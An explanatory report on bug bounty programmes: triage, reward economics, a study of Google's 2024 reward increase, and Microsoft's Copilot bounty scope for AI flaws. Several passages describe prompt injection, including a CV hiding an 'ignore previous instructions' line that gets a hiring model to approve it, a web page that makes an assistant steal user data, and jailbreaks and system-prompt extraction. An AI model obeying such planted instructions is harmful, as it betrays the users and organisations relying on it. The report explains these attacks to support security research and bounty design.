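# Bug bounties for AI systems: rewards, temporary increases, scope and what they find

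## How a bug bounty works and what AI systems change

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its systems, provided the reports meet published rules. These outsiders are known as security researchers or bug hunters. Some hunt full time, some work for other companies and a few are academics. According to *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company Sophos' account of its own programme, the first recognisable scheme dates from 1995, when Netscape invited researchers to look for security flaws in a test version of its web browser. Google has run a bounty since November 2010. In the last few years, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened bounties that cover AI systems.

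The main attraction of a bug bounty is that the organisation pays only for results. But it has to decide what counts as a result, which is much harder for a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) than for a web browser.

### From report to payment

Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes how the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser handles a security report. Suppose a researcher finds that a specially built web page can make the browser run an attacker's code. The researcher files a report through a web form, ideally with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof of concept (a working demonstration that someone can exploit it). The report joins a queue that only the researcher and a few staff can see, so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before it is fixed.

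The organisation then triages incoming reports, which means reading, reproducing and ranking them. At Chromium, an engineer known as the security shepherd does this with some help from software. The shepherd checks that the report contains enough information, tries to reproduce the flaw, looks for earlier reports of it and rates the harm it could do. The report then goes to the developer best placed to fix the flaw.

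Companies that run bounties on behalf of others do the quick checks first. One is whether a report is in scope, meaning that it concerns a product and a kind of flaw for which the programme will pay. Bugcrowd's *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) puts this check before the check for duplicates, and both before reproducing the flaw, since comparing a report with a list takes minutes and rebuilding an attack can take hours. *Bug Bounty or Bust! The Art of Triage*, from Bugcrowd's rival HackerOne, advises staff to mark an out-of-scope report "Not Applicable" and explain why. If the report is in scope but staff cannot reproduce the flaw, they mark it "Needs More Info" and the researcher has to supply more.

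A duplicate is a report of a flaw that the organisation already knew about or somebody else reported earlier. It normally earns nothing, however good the work. Google uses the phrase "First in, best dressed" for this in the rules for its general programme.

A flaw's severity is a rank, assigned during triage, based on the harm it could do. The ranks are usually low, medium, high and critical, but some programmes use numbers. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes a scale from P1 to P5 on the reporting platform it runs for federal agencies, with larger payments for more severe ranks.

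Chromium fixes a flaw before paying the researcher who reported it. A developer repairs the code and normally adds a test that will catch the flaw if it returns. Once the developer marks the flaw as fixed, a panel of security staff weighs the flaw's severity, the quality of the report and whether the researcher proposed a repair, and then the finance team pays. Chromium normally makes the report public fourteen weeks after the fix.

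Under Google's general rules as of February 2025, a panel sets the reward based on what the flaw gives an attacker and how sensitive the affected service is. In one of Google's worked examples, a flaw on an ordinary google.com service lets a stranger fetch a user's saved address, and the listed reward is $13,337. A report of exceptional quality, with a proposed fix and an analysis of the root cause, earns one and a half times the listed amount, and a poor one earns half. The same flaw could therefore earn a researcher anywhere from about $6,700 to about $20,000.

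This process can be quick. In May 2020, researchers at the German company Code White reported a flaw in a Sophos firewall at 22:48. Sophos confirmed receipt 68 minutes later, reproduced the flaw by 12:23 the next day and began sending out a fix that day. Eleven days later, the researchers reported a possible way around the fix, and Sophos had to issue a second one. Sophos chose this case as a model of good practice, so it is hardly typical.

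### Disclosure programmes and hired testers

An organisation can also take reports without paying for them. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a channel for reporting flaws that comes with the promise of a response but no payment. Vought (2020), in *Improving Vulnerability Identification, Management, and Remediation*, a memo from the White House budget office, ordered every US federal agency to publish a disclosure policy and left bounties optional. The memo compares the main ways of getting someone to look for flaws:

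| Arrangement | Who looks | What they get | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure programme | Anyone | Typically recognition | Broad: anything that could be a security risk |
| Public bug bounty | Anyone | Recognition, cash or another reward | Slightly narrower: key systems, and flaws that need a fix |
| Private bug bounty | Invited researchers | Recognition or a high-value reward | One particular part of a system |
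| Hired penetration testers | A contractor | A fee under contract | One particular part of a system |

Unlike hired testers, bounty hunters are not paid if they find nothing, so they bear the financial risk of an unsuccessful search.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 36% had no public channel. The rest gave little more than a contact address.

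Whether or not they are paid, researchers need safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against those who follow its rules. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* offers companies two standard versions, one for ordinary software and one for AI research. The AI version covers probing a model's behaviour and getting past its safety measures. Adopting either version does not widen the scope of a company's bounty, so a researcher can have legal protection for work that earns no reward. Among AI companies with a reporting channel, Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

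### What a report is worth to each side

A researcher deciding whether to hunt faces a simple sum:

expected gain = p × q × R − c

Here p is the chance of finding a real flaw, q the chance that the flaw is in scope and not already reported, R the reward and c the cost of the hunt, mostly time. As an illustration, if p = 0.1, q = 0.6, c = $400 and R = $5,000, the hunter earns 0.1 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $300 on average, for a net loss of $100. Doubling the reward to $10,000 raises average earnings to $600, for a net gain of $200. The break-even reward is about $6,700.

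For most people, p is low. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's records and found that most reports lead to no confirmed flaw in a product, and that the vast majority of newcomers never find one. They suggest that participants are either professionals, who treat hunting as a major source of income, or incidental researchers, who come across a flaw while using a product for something else. For incidental researchers, c is little more than the time it takes to write the report, so raising an already decent reward changes little. Professionals need rewards that make up for long searches that find nothing, so R matters much more to them. Consistent with this, reports of the most valuable flaws increased after Google raised its top rewards in 2024.

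The organisation has a sum of its own:

cost per valid report = average reward + triage cost per report × reports received per valid report

A report is valid if triage confirms that it describes a real flaw within scope. Meta received around 13,000 submissions in 2025 and paid over $4 million for almost 800 valid ones (Meta, 2025). That is roughly 16 submissions and $5,000 per valid report. In 2024, there were about 17 submissions per valid report and the average payment was about $3,900, according to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). Neither account includes the cost of triage. If reading and checking a report cost $100, for example, each valid report in 2025 would have cost Meta $5,000 + $100 × 16 = $6,600.

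In a programme with small rewards, triage can cost more than the rewards themselves. Since December 2017, Sophos has paid for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 submissions, at an average of about $447. With the same assumed $100 of triage per submission, each paid flaw cost about $975, more than half of it for triage. Bad cases will cost more than $100 to triage. Sophos engineers recently spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. AI tools were already flooding many programmes with worthless reports at the time.

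Vague scope leaves both hunters and the organisation worse off. Suppose clear rules give q = 0.6 and vague ones give 0.4, because hunters spend more time on flaws that turn out not to count. At a reward of $5,000, the average hunt now loses $200 instead of $100. The organisation receives the same number of reports, but a third fewer are valid, so it reads 24 for each valid one instead of 16, and its cost per valid report rises from $6,600 to $7,400. To return hunters to their earlier position, it would have to raise the reward to $7,500, and each valid report would then cost $9,900, 50% more than under clear rules. These numbers are also illustrative, but clarifying what counts is plainly cheaper than offering a larger reward.

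In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that scope often stays ambiguous even after a careful reading of the documents. Only 18% of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

### What AI systems change

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary security flaws. If a chatbot service shows one customer another customer's files, that is a data leak, and the language model's involvement hardly matters. When company policies describe a flaw by the security rule it breaks, such as access to someone else's data, they accept it in 91% of mentions, according to Piao and colleagues. The disagreement is over flaws in how the model itself behaves, and two kinds come up constantly.

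Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model follows the instruction. This is indirect, or third-party, prompt injection, because the attacker's text is in content the system reads for someone else.

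A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its rules forbid. In a mild case, a user might get a polite customer-service bot to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed pirate. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many questions.

In the prompt injection example, the hidden line harms the recruiter, while in the jailbreak example only the user sees the pirate swear. This difference largely explains why companies treat the two so differently. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions and jailbreaking in only 3 of 11, a wide gap, though the counts are small. Google's stated reasons for rejecting jailbreaks included that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may be infeasible.

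AI models also make triage harder, starting with reproducing the reported flaw. A browser flaw normally keeps working on the same version, but a language model can give different answers to the same input, so an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Meta excludes some AI reports because the behaviour "cannot consistently be reproduced". OpenAI (2026), in the rules of a bounty for safety problems, requires a third-party prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works exactly half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so an engineer who gives up after three attempts will wrongly reject a fair number of valid reports. Testing each attack more times reduces these errors but makes triage more expensive.

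Staff also have to test the same setup the reporter used, because one model may come in several versions and modes, and people may reach it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

Fixing the problem is even harder. In an SQL injection, a well-known attack on websites, someone types database commands into an ordinary form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A harmful answer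 also doesn't come from a single faulty line of code. OpenAI gave this as its reason for keeping model safety out of its security bounty in July 2024, writing that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may make the harmful answer rarer without ruling it out. In a program like Chromium's, where the reward panel meets after the bug is fixed, such a report might never reach the panel.

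That is a fair argument against paying for every bad answer. It is weaker against paying for prompt injection reports, because the company can often limit the damage in the ordinary software around the model. David C recommends restricting what the system can do, so that a fooled model cannot do much harm. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code, although its disclosure policy did not mention AI.

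Last, one model can fail in countless ways, which makes the duplicate check much less reliable. Google's staff merge reports when they trace them to the same underlying problem. They may be unable to do this with two differently worded jailbreaks, because no line of code shows whether the jailbreaks exploit one weakness or two. If the company counts every new wording as a new flaw, it could keep paying indefinitely, since an attacker can always rephrase. If it counts all the wordings as one flaw, q drops to almost zero for everyone after the first reporter, and sensible researchers stop looking.

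The same attack may also work on models from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share reports with each other by default, so the researcher has to file separately with each company, on forms that require different information. The extra filing adds to c, and whether it adds to R depends on how many of those companies pay for that kind of flaw.

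## Google's 2024 reward increase and its measured effect

A larger reward makes more bug hunts worth a researcher's time, but a company can't tell from that how many more bugs it will get for its money. The best evidence comes from Google, which more than tripled its top reward in July 2024. Wang and colleagues later studied Google's internal records and found that reports of the most valuable bugs rose sharply after the increase. Their evidence that the increase raised the total number of bugs reported is much weaker.

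All six authors were affiliated with Google, and one, Krzysztof Kotowicz, had co-written the announcement of the increase. They were assessing their own employer's decision with data that outsiders cannot check. To their credit, they report the tests that did not detect an effect as well as those that did.

### What Google changed

Rewards in Google's general programme had barely moved since 2013. In the announcement, which TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards* quotes, Kotowicz and a colleague, Sam Erb, explained that Google's systems had become more secure and that bugs now took much longer to find. In terms of the hunter's sum, p had fallen and c had risen, so R had to rise to keep people looking. The new amounts applied from 11 July 2024. These are some of the listed rewards before and after:

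| What the flaw allows | Most sensitive products | Ordinary Google products | Lowest-priority products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $31,337 → $101,010 | $31,337 → $75,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 → $75,000 | $13,337 → $50,000 | $1,337–$5,000, unchanged |
| Running code in a user's browser or app | $7,500 → $20,000 | $3,133.70 → $10,000 | $100 → $200 |

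The new maximum was $151,515, including the 1.5 multiplier for an exceptional report. Rewards rose most for flaws that expose files or databases, increasing more than fivefold on the most sensitive products. The listed reward for the flaw in the earlier example, which lets a stranger fetch a user's saved address, rose from $5,000 to $13,337. Rewards hardly changed for the lowest-priority products, which include some companies that Google has bought.

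Wang and colleagues counted the distinct security bugs that Google's staff confirmed from reports submitted between January 2023 and December 2024. This period covers the 18 months before the reward increase and the six months after it, starting with July 2024. Their main dataset has 957 bugs from 487 researchers, although their monthly averages imply a total of about 927. The dataset covers the general programme and the Cloud programme, which split from the general programme in October 2024 and has similar rewards.

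The study left out bugs from research grants and invitation-only hacking events to measure the response to ordinary rewards. Google held two such events in the six months after the increase and paid $370,000 in rewards at them, according to its review of 2024 (Google, 2025). The study's averages imply about $1.2 million in ordinary rewards over the same six months. The events and grants took up some of the best hunters' time, so leaving out those bugs probably makes the increase look less effective than it was.

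For comparison, the study also includes 367 bugs from 199 researchers in two Google programmes whose listed rewards had stayed much the same since 2022. One covers open-source software, and the other, the Abuse programme, covers product features that people can misuse. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of changing a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that go undetected. If something other than the reward increase had led to more reports, such as a general surge of interest in bug hunting, reports to these two programmes should have risen too.

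### Did more bugs come in?

The main programme received an average of 35.4 bugs a month before the reward increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of 12.94 (95% confidence interval 3.86 to 22.02), or about 37%. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but an existing upward trend easily could. If the monthly count had risen by one bug each month throughout the two years, the last six months would have averaged 12 more than the first 18, even if the July reward increase had no effect.

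To allow for a trend, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the months before the increase and another to the months after it:

Y = α + β₀T + β₁D + β₂DT + ε

Y is the number of bugs in a month, and T is the number of months since July 2024, negative for earlier months. D is 0 before July 2024 and 1 from then on, and ε is random noise. The earlier line has level α and slope β₀. If hunters responded at once, the later line should start higher than the earlier one ended, and β₁ measures that jump, as in a regression discontinuity design. But good bugs can take months to find, so the response might instead appear as a steeper slope. β₂ measures that change, as in a regression kink design.

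Neither method gives a firm result for the total. The estimated jump is 10.08 bugs a month, with an interval from −8.01 to 28.16 (p = 0.27). The estimated change in slope is −11.04, and its interval also includes zero. Six months of data after the change is very little for this kind of analysis, so the increase may well have had an effect on the total that the study was too small to detect.

A third test, the Chow test, compares the fit of two separate lines with that of one line through the whole period. Two lines fit better (p = 0.004), so something changed around July 2024, but the test cannot show what caused the change.

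The rise in the total number of bugs may have come largely from publicity for the new Cloud programme, which Google launched at a hacking event attended by 40 of its top researchers. Before Google split off that programme, about 40% of the bugs in the general programme concerned Cloud products. When Wang and colleagues removed all of these, leaving 500 bugs, the rise disappeared. Another possible reason it disappeared is that in December 2024 Google offered a large grant to a few top hunters in the general programme, which drew them away from their usual work there. It made no such offer in the Cloud programme. Under either explanation, the 37% figure is a poor guide to the effect of higher rewards alone.

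The results are clearer for the bugs Google most wanted, which Wang and colleagues identified by tier, severity and merit. Top-tier bugs affect Google's most sensitive products or have global impact. Severity describes the attack itself. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality as high merit.

| Group of bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Estimated jump in July 2024 | p-value of the jump |
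|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.1 | 0.27 |
| Top tier | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 6.3 | 0.42 |

All three groups of bugs grew, and the simple before-and-after differences are all statistically significant. Once the analysis allows for a trend, only the jump in top-tier bugs is significant at the 5% level. The high-merit result narrowly misses that threshold, and the severity result is far from it. The rises in top-tier and high-merit bugs remain when Cloud bugs are excluded, and the comparison programmes had no significant change in any group.

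In another check, Wang and colleagues tracked the gap between the main programme and the comparison programmes, then repeated the analysis as if one of the comparison programmes had received the increase. The gap appeared to widen only in the real case. With only three programmes in total, they treat this as a visual check rather than a formal test.

The top-tier result rests on very few bugs. The study's averages and percentages imply about 6 in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after. The column headings in Google's reward table also changed in July 2024 along with the amounts, and the study doesn't explain how earlier bugs were assigned to tiers. After the increase, bugs in ordinary products (Tier 2) fell from roughly 10 a month to 7. Hunters may have moved from ordinary targets to more valuable ones, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but a change in how Google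 classified its products would produce much the same pattern. The rise in high-merit bugs doesn't depend on tiers, so it is useful as a second piece of evidence.

### What an extra bug cost

Economists measure this response with the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. Wang and colleagues used the average reward Google paid, which was far below the listed maximums. About half of the bugs had no tier, which often meant no reward.

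| Group of bugs | Change in bugs per month | Change in average reward | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +37% | +177% | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | about +900% | about +124% | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The severity and merit figures can be checked against the published averages (55.05 ÷ 229.80 = 0.24 and 211.11 ÷ 157.05 = 1.34). The two percentages for the top tier are inferred from other numbers in the study. The top tier's interval is very wide, but all of it lies above 1. The high-merit interval includes both weak and very strong responses.

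The average reward is an imperfect measure of price, because it also rises when hunters find better bugs or reviewers become more generous. In the comparison programmes, it rose by 76% although the listed rewards had not changed. Some of the 177% rise in the main programme could have similar causes. If so, the actual price rose by less than 177%, and hunters responded to it more strongly than an elasticity of 0.21 implies.

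An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), used a different method and estimated almost the same overall elasticity, 0.1 to 0.2. Its data came from HackerOne, where Ng worked. The study analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations from programmes of many sizes between August 2014 and January 2020, which together had received over 50,000 valid reports. Its regression related the number of valid reports in a month to the logarithm of the average bounty, the programme's age, the company's revenue and several other factors.

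In the main model, the coefficient on the bounty is 0.79, so a 1% larger bounty is associated with about 0.008 more valid reports a month. The median programme received four valid reports a month, so this is an increase of 0.2%, or an elasticity of about 0.2. Doubling the average bounty would bring such a programme roughly one more valid report every two months.

Sridhar and Ng concluded that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money, and that a company with a small budget can still benefit from a bounty. Their data don't fully support the first conclusion. They used statistical techniques to deal with two-way causation in the number of new programmes and the time taken to fix bugs, but not in the size of the bounty. They also had no measure of severity or scope. Severe bugs pay more and are harder to find, so a programme with high average bounties may receive few reports for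 reasons unrelated to how hunters respond to money. Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimate the elasticity as a result.

Most bugs in Google's data are of modest value, and the number reported responds little to higher rewards. Because these bugs dominate the average, a company that wants a few excellent reports could look at the overall elasticity of 0.2 and wrongly conclude that raising its top rewards would be pointless.

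Elasticities don't directly show what an extra bug costs. A company that raises its rewards pays more for every bug, including those it would have received anyway:

cost per extra bug = R₁ + (R₁ − R₀) × Y₀ ÷ (Y₁ − Y₀)

After Google increased its rewards in 2024, the average reward for high-severity bugs rose from $2,292 to $7,558. Google's monthly spending on them rose from about $22,600 to $115,900 for 5.45 more bugs a month, or roughly $17,100 per extra bug. For high-merit bugs, the average reward rose from $5,064 to $13,017 and monthly spending from about $7,600 to $60,800. That brought 3.17 more bugs a month, at about $16,800 per extra bug. One bug can belong to both groups, so adding the two spending increases together would count some of the money twice.

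An extra high-merit bug and an extra high-severity bug cost Google about the same. For each extra high-merit bug, Google paid the finder $13,017 on average and spent about $3,800 on higher rewards for bugs it would have received at the old rate. For each extra high-severity bug, it paid the finder $7,558 on average and spent about $9,600 on those higher rewards. A company that looked only at its average reward would therefore underestimate the cost of an extra high-severity bug by more than half.

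These costs assume that the increase caused the whole rise in each group. If it caused only half, each extra bug cost about $28,500 in the high-merit group and about $32,000 in the high-severity group. They also exclude the cost of triage. Wang and colleagues leave open whether Google's own engineers and tools would have found the same bugs a little later, in which case Google paid only to find them sooner.

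### Who responded to the money

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had reported to the programme before, from newcomers to see who found the additional valuable bugs. Veterans found more top-tier and high-merit bugs after July 2024, while their share of all bugs stayed much the same. This suggests that the higher rewards led people who were already hunting at Google to look for more valuable bugs. Many of them may already have been able to find such bugs but had not thought it worth the effort.

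The number of newcomers each month hardly changed after the increase, but some of the new arrivals were unusually good. Wang and colleagues compared how many bugs newcomers found in their first six months, depending on whether they joined before or after the increase. The later group included several highly productive people, so the difference between the groups wasn't due to just one person. Few of the newcomers who found valuable bugs had come from Google's other programmes. They might have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because the pay was better, or moved from other companies' bounty programmes. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. If many did move from other companies' programmes, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

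Asking hunters what they want gives a similar picture. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, first asked 56 hunters to list whatever influenced their work. They reduced the answers to 54 factors, had 159 hunters rate each one, and interviewed 24 people about their reasons. From the ratings, they calculated a weight π for each factor, such that the chance of a hunter preferring factor j to factor k is:

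πⱼ ÷ (πⱼ + πₖ)

Money ranked first among the benefits of bug hunting, with a weight of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. A hunter would therefore rank money above learning only about 53% of the time (0.191 ÷ 0.361). Reputation ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers because it had a larger role in earlier work.

Scope (weight 0.156) mattered more than expected reward (0.120) when hunters chose a programme. Hunters explained that they look for signs that they will find something. Seven of the 24 interviewees said that a programme's table of rewards was a poor guide to what they would earn, because their earnings depend more on how many bugs they can find. The top three difficulties of the work were, in order, slow or missing responses, disappointment with the response, and unclear scope.

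The interviews also help explain why elasticities differ so much. Three hunters who specialised in severe bugs wanted large rewards for those and cared less about the rest. Three others looked mainly at payments for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find anything critical. Tripling the top reward gives the first group a strong reason to change what they do and the second group almost none. Programme managers at HackerOne told Sridhar and Ng that new hackers care little about the size of rewards and that the best hackers, who have more options, care more.

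Most people in the rating survey were not making a living from bounties. Of the 115 who gave their income from bug hunting, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year and 12 earned at least $75,000. Akgul and colleagues recruited largely among people with publicly visible reports, so they probably missed many who tried bug hunting and gave up. People also aren't always good at saying what motivates them, so a hunter who sincerely rates learning almost as highly as money may still switch programmes when the reward triples.

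Economists have included the differences between hunters in formal models. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) treats a bounty as a two-stage game. First, the company chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor bugs. Then three kinds of hackers decide how hard to search. Experts can find both kinds of bug. Non-experts look only for minor bugs, because the model assumes they can't find severe ones. Malicious hackers look only for severe bugs, which they can exploit for profit. Whoever finds a bug first gets the benefit.

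In the main version of the model, experts look only for severe bugs, and each one's effort is:

effort = K(r + p) ÷ ((n + m)c)

In this version of the model, experts' search effort depends on the bounty, the reputational value of finding a severe bug, the cost of searching, the chance that the software still contains such a bug, and the numbers of experts and malicious hackers. A larger bounty makes experts search harder, so they are more likely to find a bug before an attacker does. But the reputational value doesn't rise with the bounty, so a 1% larger bounty raises effort by less than 1%. The model therefore cannot produce the elasticities above 1 that Wang and colleagues found for top-tier and high-merit bugs, unless the higher reward also attracts more experts.

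An appendix lets experts divide their time between severe and minor bugs, and there the response can be much stronger. Each expert's effort on severe bugs is then:

effort on severe bugs = (A − B) ÷ (c − 1)

A is the expected payoff from a little more effort on severe bugs, and B is the payoff from the same effort on minor ones. If c = 2, A = 0.12 and B = 0.10, the expert puts 0.02 units of effort into severe bugs and 0.08 into minor ones. If A rises by 25% to 0.15, effort on severe bugs rises by 150% to 0.05, while effort on minor bugs falls to 0.05 and total effort remains 0.10. In this illustrative example, a modest change in pay can have a large effect on severe bugs without anybody working more. That fits Google's results well, because bug numbers rose steeply at the top and fell in ordinary products, while the change in the total was uncertain.

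Gal-Or and colleagues also calculate what a company should pay. The best bounty for a severe bug rises with the damage an attack would do and with what attackers stand to gain. It falls as the reputation gained from finding a bug becomes more valuable, so a famous company can pay somewhat less. For a minor bug, the best bounty is half of what it would cost the company if an ordinary user found it first. If a company can choose how many experts to invite, their formula puts the best number at about half the expected number of malicious hackers, because each additional expert makes the others search less hard.

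Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a bounty raises a company's profit whenever it is worth offering positive rewards, and that the company will release its software earlier, with more bugs in it. Their analysis is theoretical and includes no estimates from real programmes. They acknowledge in a footnote that their profit calculation leaves out the cost of reading invalid reports, which is a serious omission for a programme with 16 submissions per valid report. They also summarise earlier work by Zhou and Hui, which was less favourable to bounties and found that they mainly benefit companies that are bad at finding their own bugs or that face many hackers who will cooperate at a reasonable price.

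### Applying the results to AI bounties

Google's increase covered general software, meaning websites, apps and cloud services. AI-specific flaws came under the Abuse programme, so they were in the study's comparison group, where listed rewards did not rise. That programme's rules list eligible AI flaws and set a maximum reward of $13,337. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* and *VRP 2025 Year in Review* confirm that AI reports belonged there until Google created a separate programme for them in 2025. The study therefore does not estimate how many more AI flaws people would find if rewards were higher.

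There is some reason to expect a weaker response to higher rewards for AI flaws. If a hunter has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, an extra $5,000 in reward adds $300 to average earnings when a found flaw has a 60% chance of being paid, but only $100 when that chance is 20%. Unclear scope and unpredictable duplicate decisions both lower the chance of being paid, and both are common with AI flaws. However, AI products are new, so easy flaws may remain. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th. Google's general programme was almost 14 years old when it raised its rewards.

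Google's increase was also lasting, whereas some AI companies offer bonuses for a few weeks or months. A lasting increase gives hunters time to learn a difficult product and a reason to keep searching after early failures. A short bonus might do less of this, and hunters might have held back some of the reports it brings in, or would have sent them later anyway. Wang and colleagues cannot test either possibility, because rewards in their study rose once and stayed up.

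Even for general software, other changes may have affected the results. A Google notice says its mobile app programme raised some rewards by up to ten times in April 2024. Google's Chrome programme raised its maximum to $250,000 that year, and Microsoft announced a hacking contest for AI and cloud products in November. These offers probably competed for the same hunters. If so, the general programme's increase was more effective than it looks. Wang and colleagues knew of no major reward changes at the main competing programmes, but they couldn't check every programme, or the brokers who buy undisclosed flaws, often for far more than a bounty pays.

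The figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. Up to September, the total number of bugs and the number of newcomers in the main programme kept growing, as did the number of newcomers who found at least one real bug. But reports to the comparison programmes rose too, partly because Google had added AI products to the Abuse programme. Rival companies were also raising their rewards by then, and AI tools for finding bugs and writing reports had become popular. Top-tier and high-merit bugs in the main programme tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters may have found many of the easier ones in late 2024. If so, the elasticities from the first six months overstate what a company can expect in the long run, because part of the response came from bugs that hunters could find only once.

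AI tools have since lowered the hunter's cost, c, for everybody, including people whose reports are worthless. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes how Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme, one of the study's two comparison programmes, in October 2026 after a sharp rise in automated submissions. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that programmes will increasingly pay for well-checked reports that make a flaw easier to fix, and less for suspicions that a machine can easily produce. A week after the pause, Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, reported that Google had quadrupled the base reward for memory-safety bugs in Chrome, having cut its Chrome rewards earlier.

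## Microsoft's temporary multipliers and hacking contests

Google's increase was lasting, whereas Microsoft has tried both lasting and temporary increases for its AI products. In November 2024, Microsoft doubled the rewards for flaws in its AI assistant, Copilot, and started Zero Day Quest, a yearly hacking contest that pays extra for AI and cloud flaws between fixed dates. The first two contests paid out about $3.9 million. It is much less clear whether the contests led hunters to find more flaws or mostly changed when hunters sent in their reports.

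### The Copilot bounty since 2023

Microsoft opened its AI bounty in October 2023 with rewards of up to $15,000. The program first covered the AI-powered version of its search engine, Bing, including a chatbot and an image generator. To prepare, Microsoft had run an invitation-only research challenge and updated its severity rules for AI. It changed the scope to Copilot in April 2024 and raised the rewards that November.

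Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program*, from February 2025, introduced rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate-severity flaws and extended the scope to more consumer versions of Copilot, including those on WhatsApp and Telegram. eWeek noted that a poor report of a moderate flaw could earn as little as $250.

The maximum is now $30,000. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, these are the rewards for a complete report as of late November 2026:

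| Kind of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code through code injection or unsafe handling of incoming data | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Getting past a login or access control, injecting database commands, or making a server send requests for the attacker | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| AI-specific flaws, and several common website flaws | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

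The $30,000 maximum is therefore for ordinary software flaws in AI products, while AI-specific flaws earn at most $8,000. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays only the highest, so a prompt injection that leaks someone's data might earn $12,000 as information disclosure.

Before February 2025, Microsoft rated Copilot flaws mainly by its severity rules for AI, so the original $15,000 maximum presumably applied to AI-specific flaws. If so, the top listed reward for AI-specific flaws has fallen by almost half since 2023, although the programme's advertised maximum has doubled.

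Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* lists higher maximum rewards for other products than for Copilot: $60,000 for its Azure cloud service, $100,000 for its login services and $250,000 for Hyper-V, which runs several virtual computers on one machine. For a bug hunter who can work on any of these, Copilot is worth choosing only if the chance of success is higher there.

Microsoft also changed its rewards for weaker reports on 20 October 2026, and now pays a tenth of the listed reward for an incomplete one. Before that, its *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC* set out three grades of report. The top two required a proof of concept that worked reliably, and the highest also required a correct analysis of the flaw. The lowest grade still earned $2,000 for a critical AI-specific flaw, compared with $800 for an incomplete report now. Reliable reproduction is harder to achieve for a prompt injection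 than for most website flaws.

### Which AI flaws Microsoft pays for

Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on other people. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a user asks an AI assistant to summarise it. In the November 2024 version of its AI severity table, Microsoft rates the attack as critical if it can steal the user's data, or take privileged actions in the user's name, without the user doing anything more. If the user has to click on something first, it rates the attack as important. An attack that only changes the summary is a content issue and earns nothing under the Copilot bounty. The same trick could produce any of these outcomes, and at current rates a critical attack earns $8,000 and an important one $4,000.

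The table also covers attempts to work out private information by questioning a model. It rates extracting another user's confidential input or reconstructing confidential training data as important, and establishing only that a particular confidential record was in the training data as moderate. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to it, is out of scope, even if those instructions are sensitive.

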